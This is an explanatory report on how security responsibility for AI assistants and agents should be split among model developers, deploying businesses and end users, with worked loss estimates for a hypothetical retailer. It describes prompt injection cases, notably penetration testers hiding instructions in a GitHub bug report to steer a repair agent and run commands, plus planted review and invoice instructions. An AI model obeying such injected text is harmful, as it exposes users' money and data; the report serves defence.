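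Anderson also compared how countries handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines. American banks had to refund the customer unless they could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible, and the banks became careless. American banks spent less on security but suffered less fraud. The comparison isn't proof, because it covers only a few countries that differ in many other ways, but it fits Anderson's explanation that people protect a system poorly when somebody else bears the loss.

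### Security by design for a refund agent

Suppose the retailer buys its assistant from a software firm, which runs it on another company's model. The retailer lets the assistant issue refunds as well as look up orders and read product reviews. The model developer would check the training data and do the adversarial training. The software firm would limit the tools and choose the defaults. Each would do the remaining steps for its own part of the system.

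The first step is *threat modelling*, which produces a ranked list that pairs each threat with a planned defence. One entry in the software firm's list might describe a stranger who plants an instruction in a review to trigger a refund, and another a shopper who asks for a neighbour's address. A small team can start from *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), an extensive catalogue of what can go wrong with general-purpose AI and what can be done about it. Threat modelling covers every kind of attack, but it helps stop them only through the design changes it prompts, such as a rule that the agent may not read reviews while it handles a refund.

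*Checking data sources* addresses data poisoning. R Street Institute's *Harnessing AI's Potential* describes poisoning as hard to counter because the attacks are relatively accessible and tools are available to help carry them out. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) calculated that an attacker could have bought enough expired web domains for $60 to control 0.01% of either of two large image collections.

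One defence is to use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever a file changes. Whoever compiles the collection records a hash for each item, and the developer discards any download that no longer matches. This catches pages that an attacker replaced after the hash was recorded, but it misses pages that were malicious from the start and discards pages with innocent edits. The developer also has a record of where each item came from, so it can trace and remove a bad source found later.

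*Adversarial training* exposes a model to attacks while it is still learning. It addresses adversarial inputs and, in a looser form, prompt injection. Madry and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described it as one problem nested inside another. Let x be a training image, y its correct label, δ a small change to the image, θ the model's adjustable numbers and L the size of its error. The developer then looks for the θ that minimises

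average over all examples of [ the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In adversarial training, the inner part searches for the change to an input that causes the largest error, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce that error. In practice, the developer attacks a batch of images, trains the model on the altered images with their correct labels, and then attacks again, because the old alterations no longer work on the updated model. If each attack takes ten rounds of calculation, training requires about eleven times as much computation as usual.

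A developer can define exactly which changes to an image count as small, but an attacker can write anything in a product review. Developers of language models therefore collect injected instructions from human testers and automated attackers, place them in simulated web pages or emails, and reward the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the instructions. This training produces a new version of the model that resists similar attacks, though other kinds may still succeed.

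*Limits on tools* reduce the damage when the model follows an attacker's instructions. The software firm draws up a list of permissions and writes ordinary code that checks every request against it before a tool acts. The code might allow refunds only on the logged-in shopper's own orders, to the card used for payment, and up to $50. Because the limits are outside the model, no wording in a review can override them. This step addresses direct and indirect prompt injection, and it also stops shoppers from extracting other people's order records.

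*Safe defaults* are the settings that apply if the retailer never changes them. The assistant would arrive with refunds switched off, unmoderated reviews excluded and logging switched on. A retailer that wants automatic refunds would have to enable them, after reading what could go wrong. The firm produces a standard configuration and a short guide to loosening it, which together address injection and data leaks that succeed because a customer unknowingly left a dangerous feature on.

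*Security testing and red-teaming before release* check whether the earlier steps worked. Security testers look for conventional faults, such as an unprotected database or a compromised code library. Red-teamers attack the agent as a criminal would, by planting instructions in reviews, trying to extract private data and sending requests designed to exhaust its computing budget. A useful report includes success rates for these attacks. In a hypothetical test, 30 of 1,000 planted reviews might redirect the model, and two of those might lead to a payment. The software firm would then know that its limits on tools had stopped most of the redirected attempts, but not all.

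*Retesting after each update* guards against old weaknesses that come back. The firm keeps every attack that ever worked and reruns them all when the model developer releases a new version, somebody edits the system prompt or the agent gains a tool. It then compares the new version with the old one. A retailer could hardly do this itself, because it may not know that the model has changed.

*Vulnerability reporting and patches* address attacks that come to light after release, including those through a compromised component. The developer publishes an address for reports, promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, ranks each report by severity, issues a fix and notifies customers. To fix an agent, the developer may retrain the model, add a filter or withdraw a tool.

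Developers do not always accept reports of security flaws. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) describes disclosing flaws to AI vendors, almost all of whom took responsibility only for the model itself. They treated prompt injection, browser weaknesses and user error as outside the scope of their security programmes. This is one team's experience, but under such a policy nobody has a duty to repair a flaw that spans the model and the software around it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures against large-scale risks. Incident reports combined with the sharing of security information were among the three measures that stood out.

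### What two penetration tests found

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe two that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. Both targets were proprietary agents, which are usually subject to stricter coding standards and security reviews than open-source ones. The team wanted to know whether these stricter controls made them safer.

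The first agent helped programmers repair bugs on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. When a project's owner tagged a bug report, the agent read it and proposed a repair. The testers' threat model included an owner who could change code and an outsider who could only file reports and comments. The outsider had enough access to do serious harm. The testers hid instructions in the formatting of a report, so that the text looked blank to a human reader but the agent read it in full. This let them steer the agent's proposed repairs and run their own commands on the machine that hosted it. From there they reached stored copies of other projects' code.

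The developers had taken precautions. They allowed only approved commands, but some of these had little-known features that could run other commands. They relied on the company's existing monitoring, which raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service. They also relied on user approval, and told the testers that anyone who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The owner had approved a report but could not see the instructions in it.

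The second target was a platform where customers could design chatbot agents. Its makers had imposed few restrictions because they assumed customers would add safeguards before deploying their agents. The testers ran unrestricted code on the platform's own machines and found security certificates, internal addresses and data left over from earlier sessions. One customer might have been able to read data left by another. Customers could not have fixed this weak separation between sessions because it was a flaw in the platform.

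Eykholt and colleagues recommend four controls for every agent:

- a sandbox, meaning a closed environment with minimal access to files and networks, for any code the agent runs;
- access rules that consider who is asking, who owns the data, how sensitive it is and what the current task requires;
- checks on everything that enters or leaves the agent;
- logs of the agent's reasoning and actions, so that investigators can find out why it misbehaved.

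All four are tasks for the firm that builds or hosts the agent, and both cases support the view that customers cannot compensate when the firm doesn't do them. But professional developers with formal review processes had failed at them too. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that agents have become too complex for typical developers as well as for users, and that calls for "secure development" will not be enough. They ask the research community for ready-made protections, such as hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple command. This extends the cheapest-preventer argument, since a few specialists could build a sandbox once for thousands of application developers.

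Two tests cannot establish how common such weaknesses are, but Eykholt and colleagues found a related difficulty in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. Its developers had added many layers of protection, but users had to manage permission lists at several levels, with complicated rules about which list took priority. A user could easily write a rule that did not do what they intended. The main session also ran outside the sandbox by default. Developers who add controls without choosing safe settings leave the hardest part of the work to users.

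### What 272 experts concluded

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is the most extensive survey of opinion on who should act. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 participants completed all of them. Participants rated only those of the 24 risks on which they claimed expertise, and 103 claimed it for security weaknesses in AI systems.

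For each risk, participants rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of three things:

- *obligation*, or how far the actor should lead efforts to address the risk;
- *capability*, or how far it has the skills and resources to do so;
- *causal influence*, or how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

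Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) did on most. The researchers report at most moderate responsibility for users and for people whom AI affects indirectly, although they describe the users' share as moderate to high in their discussion.

NHI Mgmt Group's *MIT's AI risk study exposes the developer accountability gap* reports full consensus that developers are "primarily responsible" (the top rating) for security weaknesses, and far lower scores for users. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes research and training on machine account security, took this from a summary by another firm, ZioSec. A comment in the study's supplement supports it, because one participant objects to "the consensus view" that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities.

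That participant argued that the weakness lies in the whole AI system rather than the model, and that no system can be expected to secure itself. Another noted that a model processes all prompts the same way, whether they come from an administrator or a user, so only safeguards outside the model can help. On both views, some of the work moves from the model developer to whoever builds the software around the model. How much of it the application developer should take is unclear from the study, because the researchers had a category for developers of specialised systems but counted any organisation that puts AI into a product for customers as a deployer. The firm that built the retailer's assistant could belong to either group.

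The participants gave reasons that closely match the economic argument. Many preferred preventive, central measures, and one compared model developers to social media platforms, which can act against misinformation more effectively than individual users. The researchers add that a safeguard in one model can reduce many risks at once.

The ratings are judgements about who ought to act. The researchers say that disagreement over them is largely about values, so more data would not settle it. They did not ask participants which protections work. They asked for a single rating of responsibility, so a 5 might mean that developers can fix the problem, that they ought to, or that they cause it. Of the participants who named their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies, whose staff might view heavier duties differently. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid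 for the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis.

The panel also judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable to nearly every risk. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's own summary, compares this to aviation and medicines, where passengers and patients suffer from failures that manufacturers and regulators have the main duty to prevent. Those industries have binding standards, enforcement and liability to make manufacturers act, but the summary describes the equivalents for AI as new or missing. A developer that slows down for security bears all the losses from the delay, while others get most of the benefit. The panel's high rating for governments therefore matters to the case for placing the burden on developers, because without rules, the party best able to prevent the harm may have little reason to do so.

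### Settings that developers cannot see

A common objection is that developers cannot foresee how customers will use their products. The same assistant might recommend shoes in one shop and handle prescriptions in another. NHI Mgmt Group argues that agents make this harder, because they choose tools and change course while they run. A developer defines the agent's initial behaviour but may not watch what it does afterwards. The group would therefore give responsibility to whoever can restrict the agent's tools and revoke its access during use.

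This objection is strongest when the retailer runs the assistant on its own machines. If the developer hosts the assistant as an online service, it can observe the assistant's actions and switch off a tool within minutes, usually faster than the retailer could. Safe defaults also reduce how much the developer needs to know. If the assistant cannot open any database until someone has classified its contents, the developer does not have to predict which retailers will connect medical records.

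Some decisions remain with the business. Only the retailer knows whether a $50 refund limit is low enough to annoy its customers or high enough to ruin it, and only its staff know which of its records are sensitive. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, the retailer is a better judge of both than the developer. The case for placing the burden on developers is therefore strongest for weaknesses that every customer shares, and weaker for risks that one customer creates through its own choices.

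### Models that leave their makers' hands

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run the model. These open-weight developers cannot monitor attacks on other people's copies, withdraw a faulty version from their machines or force them to install a better one. Users can also train the model further and weaken its protections, deliberately or by accident. If the $5 million fix in the invented example reached only 2,000 of the 10,000 customers, the other 8,000 would still need filters, which would cost $16 million.

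A developer that publishes its model's weights can still check its data, use adversarial training, test the model before release and publish what it found. These steps matter more when the developer cannot recall the model, because it has only one chance to get them right before copies spread.

The later steps pass to whoever builds a product on the model. The GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues attacked ran on open-source models that its makers hosted themselves. The testers got in through prompt injection, but the damage spread because of the agent's command tool and poorly isolated machine, both of which the product's makers controlled. For a finished product, then, using an open-weight model moves much of the burden from the model's developer to the product's developer, not to the customer. A business that downloads a model and builds its own assistant takes on the role of application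 developer.

### Fixed costs and small developers

Heavy duties may also favour large firms, because many security costs are fixed. A red-team exercise or a reporting programme costs much the same whether a product has many users or few. The hypothetical $5 million fix costs $500 per customer for a developer with 10,000 customers, but $25,000 per customer for one with 200. The smaller developer would have to raise its prices steeply or leave the market, even if its product were otherwise better.

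Fewer developers could make everybody less secure. Customers with fewer alternatives have less power to demand better protection, and one flaw in a dominant product exposes more of them at once. The Delphi panel ranked concentration of power among the five most severe AI risks, so some of the experts who would give developers the heaviest duties also have reason to worry about how those duties might affect competition. The researchers also warn that developers under competitive pressure may lobby for weaker rules.

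Lawmakers could scale developers' duties to the danger their products pose. A start-up whose chatbot only recommends shoes does not need the same tests as a firm whose agent moves money, regardless of either firm's size. Ready-made protections would also lower fixed costs, because a small developer could adopt a hardened sandbox that it could not afford to build. But thousands of products would then depend on the same sandbox, and an attacker who escaped it could use the same method against all of them.

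## The case for making the business that deploys AI own the risk

However well the developer does its work, some decisions stay with the retailer, such as which records are sensitive and how large a refund the assistant may issue. For this reason, some people argue that the business that deploys an AI system should own its security risk. The business would decide whether to accept, reduce or avoid the risk, and would answer for the result even when a supplier's mistake contributed to it. Developers would still have to build secure products, but supporters of this view argue that only the business has the facts to judge whether a particular system is safe enough for a particular job.

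### What only the business knows

The developer of an AI assistant can list the file types it reads, but only the retailer using it can find out that a folder labelled "Orders" also holds scanned passports. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats a model as being as sensitive as the data it learned from and the data it can reach. The same assistant is a much larger risk when a shop connects it to the payroll than when the shop connects it to a list of opening hours.

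It is hard to control what an assistant reveals once it has access to data. A conventional database query returns exactly the fields that a programmer specified, but an assistant that searches by meaning returns whatever seems relevant to the question, so nobody can list in advance everything it might disclose. The safest time to protect a sensitive folder is therefore before anyone connects it to the assistant, and the business makes that connection.

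The business is also best placed to estimate how much harm a failure would do. MinnaLearn compares a system that sets the brightness of a room's lights with one that sets a patient's dose of medicine. An attack on the dosing system is plainly worse for most people, but a company that makes light bulbs might worry greatly about an attack on the lighting system, because it could shorten the life of its product. A developer that sells to both hospitals and light-bulb makers cannot give a weakness a single severity rating that suits them both.

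Finally, the business decides whether to use AI at all. The UK code requires whoever is considering an AI system to document the problem it is meant to solve and the possible security risks. Sotiropoulos advises a firm that only wants to summarise text or sort messages by mood to consider a program built for that one task, because a large language model adds complexity and risk. He also suggests a simpler model for fraud detection if the firm has to explain its decisions. For the retailer, a web form that accepts an order number and displays the delivery date would do part of the assistant's job. Attackers could not manipulate the form with written instructions, but a supplier of assistants has little reason to recommend it.

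### Regulators, security agencies and vendors

Financial regulators have long applied this approach, because banks bought computing services from outside firms well before they bought AI. In *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators told banks that using a supplier does not reduce their own responsibility to operate safely and obey the law. They described a cycle in which the bank plans the relationship, investigates the supplier, negotiates a contract, monitors performance and prepares for the relationship to end. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, keeps financial firms fully responsible for their legal obligations when they buy in computing services and requires them to keep a register of those contracts. Both sets of rules are general, but they cover a bank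 that rents an AI model.

Security agencies have given similar advice for AI. The US National Security Agency published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with other US agencies and partners from the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It is for organisations that run another firm's AI system on their own machines or in a private cloud. The agencies advise these organisations to ask the developer for its threat model, test the system before and during use, and fully re-evaluate it before switching to a new version. CISA and the NCSC both took part, although they also want developers to carry most of the burden. The two positions are compatible if developers remove the weaknesses that all customers share and each business handles the remaining risk in its own setting.

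AI vendors also ask customers to accept part of the risk. Anthropic, for example, leaves customers to choose an agent's tools and permissions. Almost all the vendors in Security Boulevard's account went further and took responsibility only for the model. Vendors save money when customers do more of the work, so their support for this view is weaker evidence than that of bank regulators, who have no product to sell.

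### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST is still preparing two sets of guidance that would help a business do this work. In a preliminary draft of one, Megas and colleagues apply NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of 106 security outcomes, to AI. They rate each outcome's priority from 1 (most urgent) to 3 (generally important but less urgent), with separate ratings for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attackers who use AI. They call the ratings subjective and expect organisations to adjust them. The public could comment on the draft until 30 January 2026, and NIST held three more working sessions that spring. The project's page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

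The second set adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects the controls that matter in one situation and explains how to apply them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five planned overlays, one each for language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The first four are about using AI. NIST had hoped to publish a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By 20 October 2026 it had listed only a concept paper and *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline for the predictive AI overlay.

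Both projects now have "super intelligence" or "SI" in their names because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US federal departments to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", but they still cover ordinary AI products. A business can already use the draft profile as a checklist, though the details are likely to change.

### Before the purchase

The process starts with an inventory, because a business cannot assess a system it has overlooked. Megas and colleagues want organisations to list their AI systems and the services their suppliers provide, and warn that AI inside bought-in software can be hard to identify. The retailer may remember its shopping assistant but miss an AI feature that arrived in an update to its accounting package. For AI used in cyber defence, Megas and colleagues would list models, interfaces, access keys, agents and data, along with each system's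 connections and permissions. Those headings would suit the retailer too, because a product's name alone doesn't show what an attacker could reach through it.

The business then checks its suppliers, starting with those whose failure would hurt it most. Megas and colleagues suggest considering how trustworthy a supplier is and how open it is about its data, training and evaluation methods. They also recommend reading the terms of service to see who owns the data and what the supplier may do with it. For a model or other component, Sotiropoulos would record the source, version, licence and history, and use a checksum, such as a hash, to confirm that nobody has altered it. A firm building a chatbot would scan its software packages for known vulnerabilities, and either read the model's published test results or run its own tests.

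Megas and colleagues give these early checks a priority of 2 or 3, but give a priority of 1 to managing a supplier's risks throughout the relationship. They also give a priority of 1 to monitoring outside service providers, because many organisations depend on them for AI. These priorities fit a market where the supplier can change the model after the sale.

### Before launch

The business's threat model differs from the developer's because it covers the actual setting. Where the developer might list "an attacker hides instructions in a document", the retailer can describe how a stranger emails a false invoice to the accounts address, the assistant reads it, and money leaves the firm's bank account that night. Sotiropoulos recommends covering ordinary cyber attacks as well as AI-specific ones, and linking each planned protection to a test that shows whether it works. He also recommends planning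 for monitoring and recovery at this stage, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

The business next estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat, a step that Megas and colleagues rate as priority 1. MinnaLearn groups impact under customers, profit, reputation and business advantage. If it paid the false invoice, the retailer would lose the money, the staff time spent tracing it, and perhaps the goodwill of a real supplier whose name the attacker used. Writing down even rough figures for each threat helps the retailer see which to address first.

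Testing should use measures that matter to the business. MinnaLearn recommends linking the AI system to the firm's performance indicators and observing how an attack would affect them. For the invoice assistant, these might be how many wrongful payments it makes and how many genuine invoices it rejects. Megas and colleagues warn that accuracy alone often fails to show whether a system performs adequately. If 990 of 1,000 test invoices are genuine, an assistant that pays all 1,000 is 99% accurate but catches no fraud.

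Before switching the system on, the business sets its permissions according to least privilege. Megas and colleagues give this a priority of 1 and recommend that each AI system have its own identity and credentials. If an AI assistant logs in as the finance manager, it can do everything the manager can, and investigators cannot later tell their actions apart. Some agents can run any code they write. Megas and colleagues advise businesses to forbid this in most cases, or to confine it to a sandbox and have someone approve and monitor it.

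### After launch

Logs let the business find out what happened. Sotiropoulos recommends keeping every version of the system prompt and recording which search terms and documents the chatbot used. For critical systems subject to compliance rules, he suggests storage that nobody can overwrite. Megas and colleagues recommend tracking network traffic from AI systems separately from other traffic, so that investigators can quickly see whether a person or an AI system started an incident. They also want organisations to make a named human responsible for each system's actions.

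An incident plan describes what that person does when something goes wrong. Megas and colleagues suggest reducing the system's access to data, tools or networks, using the logs to identify the problem, and restoring an earlier version of the model. They also suggest including suppliers in the planning. They acknowledge that restoring an earlier version does not help if it has the same weakness. The retailer may also have no earlier version to restore if it rents a model online. The retailer therefore needs a way to work without the assistant, such as having a clerk who can approve invoices by hand for a week.

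The business tests again whenever the system changes. According to Megas and colleagues, even a small change can have effects that nobody can predict without making it and testing the result. If the supplier lets customers stay on a fixed version of the model, the retailer can test the new version before moving to it. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the retailer can run the same test invoices every week and investigate if the results change. It could also ask for advance notice in its contract, although a small customer may not get it.

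### An invented example: 100 false invoices a year

Suppose the retailer's accounts assistant reads emailed invoices and can pay up to $200,000 without approval. Criminals send it 100 false invoices a year with hidden instructions to pay them. Each has a 1% chance of success, and each success costs the full $200,000. These figures are invented.

Each message fails with a probability of 0.99. If the attempts are independent, all 100 fail with a probability of 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

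1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 63%.

The expected number of successes is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which makes the expected annual loss $200,000. In about 37% of years the retailer would lose nothing, in another 37% it would lose one payment, and in 26% it would lose two or more. A first year without losses would therefore not show that the assistant is safe.

The expected loss is the number of hostile messages, times the chance that each succeeds, times the cost of a success. The retailer can reduce any of the three. It could accept invoices only from the addresses of registered suppliers, which in this example blocks 80 of the 100 messages. It could buy a filter that halves the success rate. Or it could cap automatic payments at $10,000 and have a clerk approve anything larger.

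| Measure | Messages that reach the assistant | Success rate | Chance of at least one success | Cost of a success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1% | 63% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Registered senders only | 20 | 1% | 18% | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Filter | 100 | 0.5% | 39% | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Payment cap | 100 | 1% | 63% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Filter and payment cap | 100 | 0.5% | 39% | $10,000 | $5,000 |

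The cap leaves the chance of a successful attack at 63% but cuts the expected loss by 95%. A filter would have to block 19 out of 20 otherwise successful attacks to do as well. The filter saves $100,000 a year on its own but only $5,000 once the cap is in place, so the retailer should set the cap before it shops for a filter. The developer could offer a payment cap as a setting, but it would not know that most of this retailer's genuine invoices are under $10,000.

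If 1% of hostile invoices succeed, a test with 100 of them has a 37% chance of finding no successes. The retailer would need about 300 failed attacks in a row to rule out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence. Few small firms would run that many tests by hand, which is another reason to limit the damage without waiting for an exact rate.

### Attackers who adapt

The formula assumes that every message has the same chance of success, independent of the others. Real attackers learn from their attempts, so they can rewrite messages that fail and reuse wording that works.

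Suppose the first success shows the attackers a wording that works, and half of their remaining messages then succeed. The chance of at least one success is still 63%, because the success rate doesn't change until after the first one. On average, about 37 messages remain after the first success, counting years with no success as zero. Half of those succeed, so the expected number of successes rises from 1 to about 19, and the expected loss rises from $200,000 to about $3.8 million.

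Attempts can also succeed or fail together, which makes losses rarer but larger. If all 100 invoices contain the same hidden text, and that text has a 1% chance of working on the assistant every time and a 99% chance of never working, the expected number of successes is still 1. But the retailer would have a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $20 million. A firm that looked only at the average would miss the possibility of bankruptcy.

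Filters are especially vulnerable to attackers who adapt. An attacker who can buy the same filter can try messages on it until one gets through, so a filter that halved the success rate in a test may reduce it much less in use. The payment cap doesn't have this weakness, because it is outside the model. However, in a year when attackers find a wording that works well, they could still collect about 30 payments of $10,000 on average, or $300,000. (The average of 19 includes the years in which they never find one.) The retailer therefore also needs a limit on the total. Suppose the assistant has to stop after paying $30,000 to new accounts until a clerk has checked them. If the clerk recognises the fraud, the attacker gets no more than $30,000, however many messages would have worked.

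The simple formula leaves out part of the value of logging and incident plans. If an attacker reuses a message that worked, a clerk who notices the first theft and suspends automatic payments prevents most of the year's losses. The formula misses this because it assumes that thefts are independent, so noticing the first does nothing to prevent the second.

### Firms without security staff

A common objection is that small firms lack the staff for all this. A shop with ten employees may have no computer specialist, let alone someone who can attack a language model. Sotiropoulos offers lighter methods for small teams: they can model threats by working through a public catalogue of attacks, use a messaging channel for reporting problems, and make one person responsible for following security news. He interprets "regularly" according to risk, so a low-risk system might need a review only once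 a year.

However, his guide does not always scale the work to the firm. He says a small organisation that develops its own language model can describe its risk assessments on an internal web page instead of adopting NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. But he recommends the full framework for the chatbot scenario, which covers both the small retailer and a large enterprise. The retailer probably has less technical knowledge than a team that can develop a model, so it has at least as much reason to use the shorter method.

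Small firms could also share the work. US banking regulators let banks that use the same supplier investigate it together, although each bank remains responsible for its own decision. A trade association could examine the three or four assistants that most of its members buy. Each member would then only have to consider its own data and permissions, and how a failure would harm it.

Setting an AI system's permissions takes less expertise than testing its security. A retailer doesn't need to understand prompt injection to decide that no software may pay out more than $10,000 without a clerk's approval. It makes the same kind of decision when it chooses which employees can sign cheques. If the supplier provides a clear setting for the limit, applying it might take an hour.

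This affects the economic argument for placing the burden on developers. In the invented comparison of 10,000 customers with a combined expected loss of $40 million, a developer's fix that prevented 75% of losses brought the total cost to $15 million. Suppose instead that each customer can limit the system's access for $200 of staff time and prevent 95% of its losses, as the payment cap does. If all the customers do this, they spend $2 million and lose another $2 million, for a total of $4 million. If only half do, the total rises to $22 million. The case for relying on businesses therefore depends heavily on how many of them act, because the total is lower than with the developer's fix only if at least 70% do.

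A safe default, such as a spending cap of zero, could raise that share, because every retailer would have to choose a figure before the assistant could pay anything.

### Buyers who cannot inspect or repair the model

The other main objection is that a business can hardly own a risk it cannot see or fix. Much of the evidence for this comes from Megas and colleagues, who say that weaknesses in AI systems are harder to predict, find and diagnose than those in other computer systems, and that some are inherent in the model or its training data. They want buyers to check that software is authentic and unaltered, partly because buyers can see so little of how other firms' tools work. They also say that a supplier's training data and methods should be open to the buyer, but a retailer on a standard contract cannot insist on this.

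Supporters answer that a business can own a risk even if it can't fix the source. A haulage firm can't redesign a lorry's brakes, but it can choose the lorry, decide what it carries and take it off the road. The US banking regulators recognise that a supplier may refuse to hand over information, and they expect the bank to look for other evidence, add its own protections or decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The retailer can likewise keep the assistant away from payments until it has better evidence.

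The argument for making the deploying business own the risk is convincing for weaknesses whose effects the business can contain, such as prompt injection. The NCSC advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk they can reduce but may never eliminate. If every supplier's model has the weakness, a business can't avoid it by changing supplier, but it can limit its losses by capping the payments the AI system can make.

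The answer is less convincing when the flaw lies in the supplier's own systems, like the weak separation between sessions that the IBM Research team found on a chatbot platform. A customer could have reduced its exposure by uploading less, but only avoiding the platform would have protected it completely. If a business needs such a service to compete and all the available ones are equally opaque, holding the business responsible would punish it without making the flaw less likely.

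A business may also ignore losses that fall on other people. The $200,000 in the invented example is the retailer's own money. If a false invoice also made the assistant reveal suppliers' bank details, and thieves then took $300,000 from those suppliers, the retailer's calculation would stay the same unless a contract or a court made it pay. The payment cap would not protect the suppliers. Banks have more reason to count such losses because their regulators hold them responsible for what their suppliers do. A retailer that owns the risk only in its internal policy can rationally accept a risk that its suppliers and customers would have refused.

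## The case for informing end users, and what user studies show

A retailer may accept a risk that its customers would refuse if they knew about it. Supporters of informing end users therefore want people to know when a product uses AI, what data it collects and how attackers could compromise it, so that they can decide whether to use it and take precautions.

### What users know that companies don't

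Some security decisions depend on facts that only the user knows. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical email that directs an AI agent to forward the user's tax documents to an attacker. An automated filter might misclassify it as a genuine request from an accountant, but the user knows who their accountant is.

Informed users can also take precautions. A shopper who learns that the retailer's assistant reads customer reviews, and that reviews can contain hidden instructions, might ignore a login link in the chat and type the shop's web address instead. One who learns that the retailer stores conversations might leave out the medical reason for a return. If enough shoppers avoided risky assistants, retailers would also have a reason to buy safer ones, which would partly correct the market failure that Anderson described.

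People who could lose money or privacy also have a claim to be told about the danger, even if knowing does not make them safer. Evidence that many people ignore warnings is a reason not to rely on warnings for protection, but it does not refute that claim.

### What users should receive

The UK code, the ETSI standard and MinnaLearn's course each expect users to receive some of the following. For the retailer's assistant, they would mean:

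- *Notice of AI.* The shopper learns that an AI system, not a clerk, is answering.
- *Data handling.* The retailer explains what the assistant records, who receives it and whether the model developer may train on it.
- *Known weaknesses.* The retailer describes attacks that nobody can yet fully prevent and what a successful one could do to the shopper.
- *Warnings about updates.* The shopper hears when a new version fixes a flaw or gives the assistant new powers, and whether to do anything about it.
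- *Help after an incident.* The retailer tells affected shoppers what leaked and how to limit the damage, for example by changing a password.
- *A way to opt out.* The shopper can use a web form or speak to a person instead, or can keep their conversations out of training data.

MinnaLearn compares opting out of AI decisions to refusing cookies on a website. The comparison is unfortunate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research that found people tend to accept consent notices without considering them when the notices look like familiar boilerplate.

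Many people do not know they can opt out of having their data used for training. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least weekly. About 54% did not know whether companies could use their data to improve models, and another 11% believed companies could not. Only 14% knew they could opt out, while 77% were unsure. The answers date from June and July 2024, so awareness may have grown since, but people who use chatbots less often may well know less.

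### What developers ask of users

Developers also ask users to take precautions. OpenAI's Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI advises people to keep the agent logged out of their accounts unless the task requires access, to check each confirmation request carefully and to give narrow instructions. It warns against prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because broad instructions make it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. OpenAI explains on its page about prompt injection that a feature called Watch Mode pauses the agent on sensitive sites if the user leaves the tab, so the user has to stay and watch it work.

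Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help page for its browser agent, advises users to start with sites they trust, create a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, and keep private information off the screen. If the agent suddenly changes the subject or opens an unexpected site, the page says users should stop it and report the problem. Anthropic strongly advises against using the agent to manage bank accounts, medical information or legal documents.

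Some of this advice is hard to follow in ordinary use. Anthropic tells users to avoid sites with content from unknown people, but most online shops publish customer reviews, so someone who followed the advice strictly could not ask the agent to compare shoes.

The companies also assign responsibility to users. Anthropic tells users that they "remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude", including purchases and messages. OpenAI's service terms of May 2026 make users "solely responsible" for what they do with connected apps, according to *Provision record*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

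Anthropic's rule makes users responsible even for actions they never saw. Anthropic announced in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that the agent could act without asking each time, with an automated safety check before every action. This is now the default in one version of the product. If an attacker's instruction gets past the check, the user is responsible for an action that only Anthropic's software reviewed. Users can choose to approve every action themselves, but that protects them only if they notice a harmful one.

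### When ignoring security advice is rational

Critics argue that such advice shifts work to the people least able to do it. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI Atlas browser comes with safety risks* (2025) accuses OpenAI of "quietly shifting the burden of safety onto unsuspecting consumers". The software developer Simon Willison praises the logged-out mode but calls it an "unfair burden" to leave security decisions to users when the agent is logged in. Security Boulevard adds that AI vendors often classify attacks as user misuse or "social engineering" (tricking the user). A vendor can then treat a design problem as the victim's mistake.

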